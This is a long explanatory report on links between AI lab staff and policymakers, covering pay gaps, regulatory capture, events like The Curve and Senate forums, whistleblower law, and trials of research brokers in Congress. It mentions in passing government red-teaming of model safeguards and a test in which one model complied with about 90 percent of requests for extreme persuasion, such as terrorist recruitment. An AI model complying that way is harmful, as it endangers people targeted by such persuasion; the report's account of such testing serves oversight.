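# Links between AI lab staff and policymakers: events, fellowships, secondments and their effects on AI governance

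## Who AI lab staff and policymakers are, and why people try to connect them

AI labs are companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have begun to write rules for these models and set up offices to test them, but the labs' researchers and engineers have much of the knowledge those offices need. Foundations, charities, government departments and the labs themselves now pay for ways to bring the two groups together, from an afternoon briefing to a new job in government or at a lab. Supporters hope that officials who know engineers will write better rules, while critics worry that the rules will come to favor the labs.

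### What each group knows

An AI lab's researchers and engineers work with models before the public sees them. They know test results that the company may never publish, and how its safety checks work in practice. Outsiders have few other ways to learn these things, because companies now build most of the important models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, cites Stanford figures showing that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier.

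Policy practitioners draft, advise on or carry out public policy. They include officials, legislative aides, regulators and think-tank analysts, and they know procedure, timing and what a government can enact. The European Union's AI Act shows why this knowledge matters. Lawmakers added general-purpose AI models to the Act late and underspecified their makers' duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study of the Act, recounts that formal standard-setting would have taken too long, so the legislature left the detail to a separate Code of Practice. An engineer who read only the Act would have missed the Code, where the practical obligations were being worked out.

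*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) lists three tasks for which governments need technical expertise: deciding what to regulate, turning broad aims into checkable requirements, and enforcing them. Governments can get some of the information for this work without personal links to lab staff. Under the Code of Practice, for example, a company must report its evaluations of a high-risk general-purpose model to the EU by the time the model goes on the market, but officials still need to judge whether those evaluations were any good.

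Technical staff differ from a lab's lobbyists and public-policy employees. The company pays a lobbyist to win particular results from government, and officials know to discount what the lobbyist says. An engineer's job is to build or test models, and an engineer who talks to an official may have no company position to defend. That can make the engineer a more credible source, but the engineer still has a financial interest in the company through a salary and often shares. The two groups also don't work in isolation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists technical knowledge alongside lobbying budgets, legal talent and close relationships with decision-makers among the assets that help companies shape draft rules.

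### The shortage of AI expertise in government

Governments could avoid some of this dependence by hiring people who already understand the models, but pay is the most obvious obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests and studies advanced models, offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 in its *Misuse Red Team* vacancy, which closed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* vacancy, also in London, offered £260,000 to £630,000. The posts differ, but Anthropic's lowest figure is about 80 percent above AISI's highest. Nearly half of AISI's top salary is already a "technical allowance" added to ordinary civil service base pay.

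*Regulating AI Agents* puts base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 in the EU AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and at $126,000 to $175,000 in AISI. Leading AI companies' European offices pay $241,000 to $422,000, excluding shares. The company figures come from salary-reporting websites and are rougher than the official pay bands, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) vacancy offered $121,785 to $197,200.

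Few AI specialists enter government. In 2024, 62.75 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry and 31.59 percent to academia, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Government's share stayed below 5 percent from 2010 to 2024.

Officials at all five US agencies that GAO examined reported limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. One team at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled even to set criteria for choosing between AI vendors. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, while the government hired about 127,000. Those totals cover every occupation, but AI work lost people too. The IRS's cuts included 63 staff from its research and analytics unit, according to CDO Magazine's *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid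 Staff Cuts* (2026). CAISI, which recruits under special rules for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Britain has a similar problem. About half the posts in civil service digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024, and 70 percent of departments had difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills, according to a parliamentary inquiry summarised in Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025). In its report on the inquiry, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee was sceptical that planned reforms would fix the shortage. In July 2026, the most senior official in the UK's science and technology department wrote to the committee that digital, data and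 cyber specialists made up about 5 percent of the civil service, against an ambition of 10 percent by 2030 (Mian, 2026). The government had no clear forecast of how many AI specialists it would need.

Higher salaries alone would not solve this. The EU AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, close to its goal of 140, but slow hiring procedures and pressure to balance nationalities had left posts open, including leadership roles. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 200 people to implement the Act. In 2024, AISI approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, about hiring some of the most sought-after people in their fields. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) calls this a new challenge.

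Temporary postings are partly a response to these difficulties. A government that cannot match a lab's salary for a whole career may still be able to borrow an engineer for a year. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) recommends both tying federal pay more closely to the market and making it easier for specialists to rotate between companies and government.

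### Four routes from a contact to a policy

A link between an engineer and an official could change policy by carrying information, building trust, bringing in recruits or exerting influence.

The most obvious reason to connect them is to share information. AISI gets access to several models before their release. Its misuse team looks for ways around the models' safeguards and shares what it finds with the labs, UK officials and other governments. An official who learns of a weakness this way can act on it early. The lab gets expert testing, but if it chooses what to show, it can also leave things out. Companies sometimes supply tests for governments too, which gives them some say in what counts as a risk. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published a test of AI risks in chemistry for government agencies through a partnership with the US center, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes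 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls CAISSI.

People share more when they trust each other. An engineer can mention a worry before being sure of it, and an official can ask a basic question without embarrassment. CAISI has advertised for a manager to maintain its partnerships with frontier AI labs. Trust may also help the company in a less healthy way, because an official who likes and respects the people at a lab may check their statements less carefully.

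Hiring lab staff brings their knowledge into government. AISI tells applicants that their colleagues will include former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. This route seems the least favourable to the company, because it loses a skilled worker, but that is less true if the recruit plans to return or still owns shares in the company.

Influence means changing a decision, either through argument or by having a seat that others lack. As the EU's Code of Practice neared completion, critics complained that several leading American companies had received privileged access and gained disproportionate influence over the final text. This route serves a company more directly than any other, but staff who disagree with their employer can use it too. An engineer who thinks the company's safety testing is inadequate, for example, can use the same access to argue for a stricter rule.

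### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence causes policy to serve the industry at the public's expense. A rule that companies like is not regulatory capture if it also serves the public well, and neither is a bad rule that officials write without industry influence.

*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by Moritz von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes three forms of capture. Materialist capture works through money and jobs, including the revolving door, in which people move between government posts and the companies those posts oversee or buy from. In cultural capture, officials come to identify with industry people, defer to their status or feel loyal to them. In information capture, companies overwhelm officials with complex material or show them evidence selected to favour the company. Friendly contact between engineers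 and officials mostly risks the cultural and informational forms, which leave no payment to trace.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells a regulator that a proposed safety test would give unreliable results. If the engineer is right, the regulator avoids a useless rule. The advice may also suit the company, because the test would have delayed its next product. Someone watching the meeting could not tell whether the advice was correct, convenient or both. *Law Proofing the Future*, drawing on the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's review of research on regulatory capture, notes that companies' expertise reaches regulators mixed with self-interest. Much depends on whether anyone in the regulator's office can check the claim or ask someone with no stake in the answer. The staffing shortage therefore matters for capture as well as competence because, in von Knebel's account, understaffed regulators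 rely more on the companies they oversee.

The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner illustrate how a regulator's lack of knowledge and its capture by industry can occur together. Reuel and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to a lack of knowledge. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the risks of the flight-control software, which ended up in a low-risk category and escaped closer scrutiny. Von Knebel lists the same disaster as a case of capture because Boeing had lobbied for decades to certify its own work. The two readings are compatible, since a regulator that knows too little has to rely on the company and then has less opportunity to learn.

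The brief's evidence on exchanges of staff is mixed, and it comes from regulation in general rather than from AI. Some studies find that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would reward competence more than leniency. Yet commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office. Von Knebel suggests that regulators wait at least two years before joining companies they oversaw, but concedes that such limits can put off good recruits. He also recommends competitive pay for specialists, public disclosure of substantive meetings with companies, and funding for public-interest groups to prepare their own technical submissions. Secondments, in which an employer temporarily lends someone to another organisation, should have explicit goals for passing on knowledge so that the host keeps the expertise after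 the person leaves.

### A ladder of results

Von Knebel further wants governments to review who took part in these schemes and what influence resulted. That requires some agreement on what counts as a result. Take an engineer who sees a hole in a draft duty to report AI accidents. The duty applies only where someone can show that a particular AI system caused the harm, and with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, harm may arise from a model, its software tools and its settings in combination. The engineer's contact with a legislative aide could then lead to five successive results:

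1. Contact made: the engineer and the aide meet.
2. Knowledge or behaviour changed: the aide understands the hole, or starts consulting engineers before drafting.
3. Policy text changed: the aide rewrites the clause.
4. Policy adopted: the legislature passes it.
5. Policy has its intended effect: companies report accidents that they would otherwise have left out, and regulators learn from them.

Organisers can count meetings from an attendance list and test knowledge with a survey. It is harder to tell whether a meeting changed a policy text, because many other things influence the text too. More than a thousand stakeholders took part in the nine-month process behind the EU's Code, and nobody could trace one of its sentences to one acquaintance without successive drafts or testimony from the drafters. An engineer who persuades an official to drop an idea before anyone writes it down may leave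 no record.

A governance outcome is a change in a law, rule, standard, testing practice or enforcement decision. New contacts and better-informed officials may lead to such a change, but they do not count as one. The change can also be for the worse, as when a company persuades officials to drop a sound rule.

### The channels compared

The channels differ in how long they last and who employs the visitor. A fellow has a fixed-term place in a policy office or institute, usually funded by a foundation, charity or company. A secondee may do much the same work but stays employed by their home organisation and is expected to return to it. An engineer on a leave of absence becomes a government employee and keeps the option of returning to the company. A full change of employer may also be temporary. For example, a technical appointment at CAISI can last up to four years and requires a confidential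 financial disclosure every year. The table shows the usual pattern, but individual schemes vary.

| Channel | Length | Who pays | Employer during the posting | Access to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, briefing or training visit | Hours to days | Organiser, sponsor or the participant's employer | Unchanged | None beyond conversation |
| Introduction through a broker, who matches people on each side | One meeting or a short series | The broker's funders | Unchanged | Advice, which the official may ignore |
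| Fellowship | Months to about two years | Usually a foundation, charity or company | Varies: the host office or the sponsoring organisation | Daily work in the host office, often including drafts |
| Leave of absence | A fixed term, often a year or more | Government | Government, with an option to return | That of a government employee in the same post |
| Secondment | Months to a few years | Home employer, host office or both | Home employer | Daily work, within limits the host sets |
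| Lasting move | Several years or open-ended | New employer | New employer | Whatever the new post carries, up to making the decision |

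## Conferences, briefings and training visits

Lab staff and officials have their briefest contact at events that last from a few hours to three days. The organiser decides who comes and often what they may repeat afterwards. Many events use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. The guest list matters because an official can spend three days learning about AI from professors and executives without speaking to anyone who builds models.

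### Stanford's boot camp for congressional staff

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, has brought congressional aides to its California campus for a short course every year since 2022. Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) counted 25 aides at the first one. LegiStorm (2024), which tracks congressional staff, found 24 in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, based on the travel disclosures aides file when an outside sponsor pays for a trip. The programme for August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 24.

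Aides generally have to apply, and VentureBeat (2023) reported that applications rose by 40 percent in 2023. Stanford looks for a mix of race, gender, party and chamber. The 2026 group included aides who handled energy, health and government spending, as well as aides who handled AI. One worked for Representative Jay Obernolte on bills for a national AI framework, so the camp reaches people who draft legislation.

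It gives them little contact with AI labs, though. Only one of the fifteen numbered sessions in 2026 was about industry's role. Its speakers were a venture capitalist, the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a senior director at Google DeepMind whose background is in law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to speak at a dinner. Most of the other speakers were Stanford academics, some of whom have company ties of their own. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who was scheduled to speak on the last evening, chairs the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

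Academics can speak more frankly about the labs than lab staff might. At the first camp, the computer scientist Percy Liang told aides that competition had made companies more guarded and that the most capable models were now privately owned. But he could describe what the labs were withholding only as an outsider.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Between September and December 2023, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young hosted nine closed-door AI Insight Forums. AI labs were among those invited. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, counted more than 150 experts and published the experts' written statements.

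Over 60 senators came to the first forum, along with the heads of Tesla, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Under the plan Axios (2023) described beforehand, only the hosts could question the speakers in the morning session, so most senators could listen to OpenAI's Sam Altman but not question him.

Senators' attendance soon fell. VentureBeat reported that about 20 senators and 60 staff came to at least part of the second forum. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that only two senators joined the hosts at the eighth, on catastrophic risks from AI, although guests and congressional staff made the room more crowded than usual.

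The eighth forum included two senior lab scientists, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI. They were among 17 guests in a session of about two hours, which allowed at most about seven minutes each on average. Schumer began by giving every guest thirty seconds to state the probability that advanced AI would end in doom. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. This is one guest's impression of a private meeting, but it shows why an official might want to know who pays an expert before relying on their estimate.

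The format also gave people little chance to get to know each other. By Miller's count, only two speakers attended more than one forum. An aide who wanted to ask Kaplan a follow-up question would have had to arrange it separately.

In May 2024, the forums' hosts published a 31-page roadmap, which they said the forums had helped to inform. It encouraged Senate committees to write AI legislation and to raise federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year. The $32 billion figure, however, came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had finished its work in 2021, two years before the forums began. IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, but *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) recorded mostly negative reactions. The roadmap made suggestions to committees and did not itself change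 any law or rule.

### Conferences for lab researchers and officials

Some newer conferences invite more people who do the detailed work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, runs the Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference in Washington with three think tanks: the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and RAND. The first, in 2025, drew over 150 people, according to FAR.AI's press release, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025). The second, in March 2026, drew over 200. Its speakers included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia and an official from the State Department, according to FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026* (2026). Participants followed the Chatham House Rule, and journalists needed the organisers' clearance to report a talk.

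Some talks were specific enough to help someone drafting a rule. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) recounts one in which Anka Reuel showed that an AI agent reported to be 90 percent accurate at screening people for benefits could have a true accuracy anywhere from 72 to 100 percent. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI presented tests in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90 percent of requests for extreme persuasion, such as recruiting someone for a terrorist group. Several rival models and Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with almost none.

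Officials at that talk learned about a weakness in a named company's product from someone outside the company. It is harder to know what officials learned from the labs, because FAR.AI's account summarises eight main talks and none of the speakers worked for an AI lab.

The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, has more lab researchers. It had 220 attendees in 2024, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025). Eli Pariser, a participant, estimated in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that it grew to about 350 in 2025. The speakers announced for October 2026 included research scientists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two members of the US House of Representatives, and officials from several states.

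The Curve, a conference run by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, is by invitation only. Tickets for 2026 cost $450 to $1,200 for individuals and $750 to $2,000 for people from institutions. Sponsors and donors also help fund the event, and the organisers offer discounts and occasionally travel support to people who cannot afford a ticket. The organisers favour small groups and one-to-one conversations, encourage people to skip sessions to talk, and provide a roster to help attendees find each other. Some sessions are held under the Chatham House Rule so that speakers can go beyond their public positions.

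Pariser's account shows how that rule makes claims harder to assess. A senior lab official said in 2025 that AI models were already writing 90 percent of the code at one leading lab. Another participant told Pariser that the claim was misleading because labs are unusually good at adapting models to their own work. Pariser named neither of them, so readers could not find out whether the first speaker had a product to sell or whether the second had ever worked at a lab.

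Several people appear on more than one of these guest lists. Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy was on the 2026 programmes of both the Stanford camp and The Curve. Representative Sara Jacobs was due to speak at The Curve two months after one of her policy advisers was due at Stanford. Repeat meetings may build trust, but adding up attendance figures overstates how many people these events reach because it counts repeat guests more than once.

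### What lab staff are free to say

Engineers who do meet officials still cannot speak freely. Employment contracts at AI companies usually forbid staff to disclose confidential information, which can include unreleased models, test results and security weaknesses. Companies also commonly want their policy teams to handle contact with government. The Chatham House Rule keeps speakers' names out of public accounts, but their contracts still apply and colleagues may be listening. For example, OpenAI's announced speakers at The Curve in 2026 included both a research scientist, Noam Brown, and a member of its national security policy staff.

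Restrictions on what lab staff can say can continue after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the clause. Former employees are often the insiders freest to talk, so a clause like this could have deprived officials of one of their better sources.

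The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows employees to reveal trade secrets to government officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection is less useful in AI than it might be in an older industry, because much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by barring developers of the most powerful models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". That term covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but does not have to show that the company broke a law. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

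However, SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they take their concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. It would protect a safety researcher who took an alarming test result to the attorney general, but not one who told a state legislator's aide over dinner that a draft testing rule was too weak, which is much closer to what happens at a conference.

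Lobbying law is less of an obstacle. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, employees count as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for the employer on lobbying over three months. A two-day conference is about 3 percent of the working days in that period. An engineer who briefs congressional offices every week could reach the threshold, which gives companies another reason to track such conversations.

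Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the 2025 Curve conference that labs should be open about the dangers they find, but acknowledged that disclosing harms could expose Anthropic to lawsuits. He raised the idea of a liability shield for companies that report on themselves, according to Pariser. A shield might well lead to more disclosure, but it would also benefit Anthropic.

### Whether events create ties

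Organisers mainly publish attendance figures, programmes and praise from participants. This evidence shows that people made contact, but little more. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026* says the event built "strong, direct relationships" between policymakers and technical experts, but doesn't say how many people stayed in touch. Participants' comments hint at changes in knowledge or behaviour. In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, for example, the economist Sam Hammond writes that attending helps Washington policy specialists see what San Francisco technologists see. However, the organisers chose to publish that comment, and a participant who learned nothing would be unlikely to write one.

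Research on other professions gives a better idea of what to expect. For *Do people mix at mixers?* (2007), Ingram and Morris held an after-work party for almost 100 business people and gave each guest an electronic badge that recorded whom they met and for how long. The average guest was already friendly with about a third of the others. Most said beforehand that they wanted to meet new people, and only 5 percent said their main goal was to strengthen existing relationships.

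The guests were nevertheless far more likely to meet and keep talking to existing friends than to strangers. The average guest was no more likely to talk to someone of the same sex, race, education or industry than to someone different. However, guests were more likely to join a group conversation if it already included at least one person of their own race.

The finding is partly encouraging for AI policy because it suggests that a difference in occupation need not stop an engineer and an official from talking at an event. The bigger obstacle may be that each already has colleagues and friends there to talk to. But Ingram and Morris studied a single party whose guests were all in business, and they could not tell from the badges whether a conversation led to anything later.

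More structured meetings can lead to collaboration. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned Harvard Medical School researchers who were interested in a new grant to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Because the assignment was random, a later difference between pairs who had shared a session and pairs who had not would be due to the session, not to existing friendships or interests.

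According to the Innovation Growth Lab, sharing a session raised the probability that two researchers would apply for a grant together from 0.16 to 0.28 percent. That is a 75 percent increase, but only about one extra joint application for every 830 pairs. The effect was larger for people in the same specialism. Even colleagues at one institution, with the same funding on offer, had apparently been missing potential partners because they had never sat down together.

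Most introductions at a conference will lead to nothing, so an event that produces two or three working relationships may have done well. A 200-person event has 19,900 possible pairs of attendees, but few of those pairs will spend 90 minutes in a small group unless the organiser arranges it.

The Harvard result probably overstates the effect a similar session would have on engineers and officials. The researchers had a concrete reason to team up. *Engineering serendipity*, which appears to study the same event, describes up to 15 grants of $50,000 each for new uses of medical imaging. An engineer and a legislative aide have no joint application to submit, and their specialisms are far apart. An organiser could give them a shared task instead, such as a draft bill on which the aide needs comments within a week. A trial in Congress, covered in the next section, tested introductions between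 researchers and policymakers more directly.

Longer events have also had some success. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* assigned 95 early-career medical researchers either to a week-long collaboration workshop or to no special programme. Those offered the workshop later reported submitting more grant proposals. The trial could not show that the workshop made people readier to collaborate, because nearly everyone in both groups had rated their readiness close to the top of the scale. Conference organisers who survey their guests could run into the same problem. People who apply for an event like The Curve are already keen to talk to the other side, so asking them afterwards how keen they are will reveal little. Organisers would learn more by asking guests six months later whom they had called.

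### Who gets into the room

People who are never invited to these events don't benefit from them. Political scientists had long struggled to tell whether money buys access to politicians, since donors may give to politicians who would have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with an experiment. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings in their districts with members of the organisation who had donated to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that the attendees were donors, but did not tell the rest. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

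The Scholars Strategy Network summary describes the people in the experiment as ordinary donors whom the offices did not already know. It suggests that big donors would find access easier still, but the experiment did not test that. The experiment also measured only who came to a meeting, and a senior official can meet a donor and then ignore the advice.

The result still matters for AI because the industry has become a large political donor. Pariser reported in 2025 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and others were launching a $100 million campaign group to oppose AI regulation. If offices respond to a company's wealth as they respond to a donor's, even a lab engineer who has never donated will find it easier to get a meeting than an equally well-informed academic. Employees who disagree with their company's position are worse off, since they can hardly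 ask its lobbyists to request a meeting for them.

Invited events can correct for this or make it worse. In Miller's assessment, technology and defence companies dominated the ninth Senate forum, on national security, where the only counterweight among the 21 guests was two civil liberties groups and one union. The 21 witnesses at six public hearings on AI oversight, held by a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, also overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). Leach argues that they used the hearings to make some kinds of regulation seem unworkable or even un-American. Anyone can check that argument against the recordings, which is impossible with a closed forum.

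Stanford's application process lets a professor invited to teach there reach two dozen congressional offices without asking any of them for a meeting. The Curve's discounts and travel support also make access easier for people without an employer to pay their costs, but only if the organisers invite them.

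## Introductions arranged by a broker: what randomised trials found

A broker asks researchers or engineers and policymakers what they need, decides who should meet and arranges the meeting, so they don't have to find each other at a conference and then think of a reason to stay in touch. The best-tested broker, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration at Pennsylvania State University, works on child and family policy rather than AI. It introduces academic researchers to congressional staff, and its developers have tested it in a randomised trial. Guillot-Wright and Oliver, in *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*, cite a count of more than 400 organisations that try to bring research into policy, few of which have evaluated their work.

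### How the broker works

One of the programme's developers described the starting point in an essay for Undark (2024). The broker first finds out what policymakers are already working on, such as the opioid crisis, and only then looks for researchers who study it. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, divide the process into seven steps:

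1. The broker's staff ask a congressional office about its policy goals for the session.
2. They recruit researchers with relevant expertise and keep a record of what each one knows.
3. They train the researchers in how Congress works, how to explain research to it and what the lobbying rules forbid.
4. They go back to the office and ask what it needs in the short term.
5. They match a team of researchers to the office and sit in on the meeting.
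6. Straight afterwards, they agree the next steps, a timetable and who will follow up.
7. The researchers answer the office's requests, the office gives feedback, and the cycle starts again.

An office might ask for a factsheet, a witness for a hearing or comments on a draft bill. Researchers can suggest wording when asked, but they must not lobby, which the programme takes to mean supporting or opposing specific legislation.

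The pilot served ten congressional offices, which made 79 requests for evidence. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 30 researchers spent around 288 hours responding. Researchers usually committed about six hours each, though ten who also took part in an event to meet staff spent roughly 70 hours with the offices. The developers put the cost at about $1,600 per office served and $444 per request.

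This makes a broker useful to people who would never leave their jobs for a year. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by two of the developers, notes that full-time fellowships can take only a handful of scientists a year. An engineer at an AI lab could probably spare six hours too, if the lab agreed.

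*Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* (Menendez, Roebuck and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in a Texas version of the programme, which consisted of a six-hour in-person course and about two hours of recordings. The recordings covered how legislators make decisions, how a bill moves through the legislature and how to run a meeting, but spent only two minutes on the difference between advocacy and lobbying. The 59 trainees rated their own policy knowledge at 24.8 out of 35 before the training and 30.3 afterwards. There was no control group, and 85 percent of the trainees had already dealt with a legislative office in the previous two years. An employee of a company that a bill would regulate would need more than two minutes on lobbying, though that may be enough for a public health academic.

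### The trial in Congress

Crowley and colleagues ran two randomised trials side by side in the 116th Congress, which began in January 2019. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to the full programme or to a control group that received publicly available research materials. Separately, they randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to a standard course on working with policymakers. Every office had agreed to take part, so the results describe only offices willing to accept help.

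For the main measure, the team reviewed 4,372 bills and resolutions from the participating legislators and checked those on children and families for research language. A bill could qualify by citing a study, reporting statistics or calling for new research. The team also surveyed congressional staff at the start and again about six months later.

In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them contained research language. Crowley and colleagues report that the share of offices introducing a bill with research language was 23.30 percent higher in the programme group than in the control group, while the share introducing one without it was 20.76 percent lower. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind, and they had not differed in the six months before the trial. The programme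 therefore seems to have changed what offices wrote in their bills without leading them to legislate more.

The 23.30 percent figure refers to offices, not bills. The paper's main text gives no confidence interval and does not specify whether the difference is in percentage points or relative to the control group. If the groups were of equal size, a percentage-point difference would mean about eleven more offices, and a relative difference only six or seven. In a later article, the developers call the difference statistically significant, which fits percentage points better. Even so, a few offices behaving differently would have changed the result noticeably.

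The survey asked staff how much they valued three uses of research. Staff in programme offices rated research 7 percent higher than the control group did as a way of understanding an issue (p = 0.04). The two groups did not differ on using research to decide what a policy should contain, or to defend or attack an existing proposal. If the programme had no effect, a single comparison would produce a p-value this low about one time in 25, and at least one of three independent comparisons would do so about one time in nine.

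The programme's effect on researchers came partly from preventing a decline. Contact with policymakers and knowledge of lobbying rules both fell in the control group during the trial, while researchers in the programme kept up their contact and learned more about the rules.

The trial found a change in policy text, the third step from a first contact to a policy that works, and further than any of the conferences can show. But the measure counts a bill that merely calls for a study as much as one built on excellent evidence, and Crowley and colleagues did not test whether the bills were any better or whether more of them became law. The developers point out that federal bills on behavioural health that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to be enacted as those that did not. That is only a correlation, since legislators who take trouble over evidence may also be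 better at getting bills passed.

The original plan for the trial was to examine legislators' official statements and social media posts as well as bills, according to the proposal published by one of its funders, the William T. Grant Foundation (2023).

### Who stayed in touch

Guillot-Wright and Oliver studied the same programme through observation and interviews. They were among the trial paper's many authors but had no part in designing or running the programme. One of them moved to the Washington area and watched 24 meetings between researchers and congressional staff. The pair also interviewed 17 policymakers, 23 researchers and five of the broker's staff.

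Most people liked the programme, but contact between a researcher and an aide tended to end with the meeting, and the study found no evidence of long-term ties. The aides got to know the broker's staff instead, because the staff scheduled the meetings, sent the emails and passed on the research. One policymaker said the researchers had not followed up but the broker's people had. A researcher who had sent in material wondered if it "just sort of disappears into the ether of the Hill".

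Many aides found meeting several researchers at once overwhelming, and some could not tell the programme apart from the Congressional Research Service, which already answers Congress's research questions. They wanted a list of topics beforehand, fewer visitors and more specific policy proposals. Most researchers did not watch the recorded training, and both they and the broker's staff found the preparation session just before the meeting more useful.

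The interviews and the survey also gave different results on aides' attitudes to evidence. Guillot-Wright and Oliver found no overall change in the interviews, whereas aides in the survey valued one use of evidence 7 percent more. Interviews with so few people could easily miss a change that small. Aides may also have rated research more favourably because they had just received free help. The wording of the bills is better evidence because it does not depend on what aides told the team.

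If both studies are right, the programme changed bills without creating many lasting ties between researchers and aides. Timely help with one bill may sometimes be enough, although organisers of AI policy events often treat lasting ties as the goal. The findings would also mean that the office comes to trust the broker. An aide who comes to rely on a broker for AI experts will need to know who pays the broker and who pays the experts.

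### Research sent by email

Meetings take a lot of staff time, so the same research group tested emailed research summaries during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (SCOPE), Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive the emails and 1,016 to receive nothing. Over about a year, the first group and their staff received up to 75 short messages, each sent in a researcher's name with a link to a one- or two-page factsheet and an offer to answer questions. The topics came partly from questions legislative staff had asked the broker.

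Legislators who received the emails published 24 percent more social media posts about COVID-19 that used research language (95 percent confidence interval: 4 to 48 percent). The absolute difference was modest, at roughly one extra post for every four legislators. Over 16 months, legislators in the email group averaged 1.59 such posts and those in the control group 1.36. About 70 percent of legislators published none.

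The team searched for about 200 phrases, such as "data shows", and did not check whether the posts were accurate. Legislators who received the emails used more terms from data analysis but wrote less about producing new research. The drop is 31 percent according to the abstract, but the ratio of 0.31 in the results table implies 69 percent. Because the control group received nothing, the trial cannot show whether the careful choice of topics mattered or whether any steady supply of research emails would have had the same effect.

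SCOPE measured what legislators said in public, which does not show whether any bills changed. Each mailing led on average to two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify, so 75 mailings would have produced about 150 exchanges among some 3,000 legislators.

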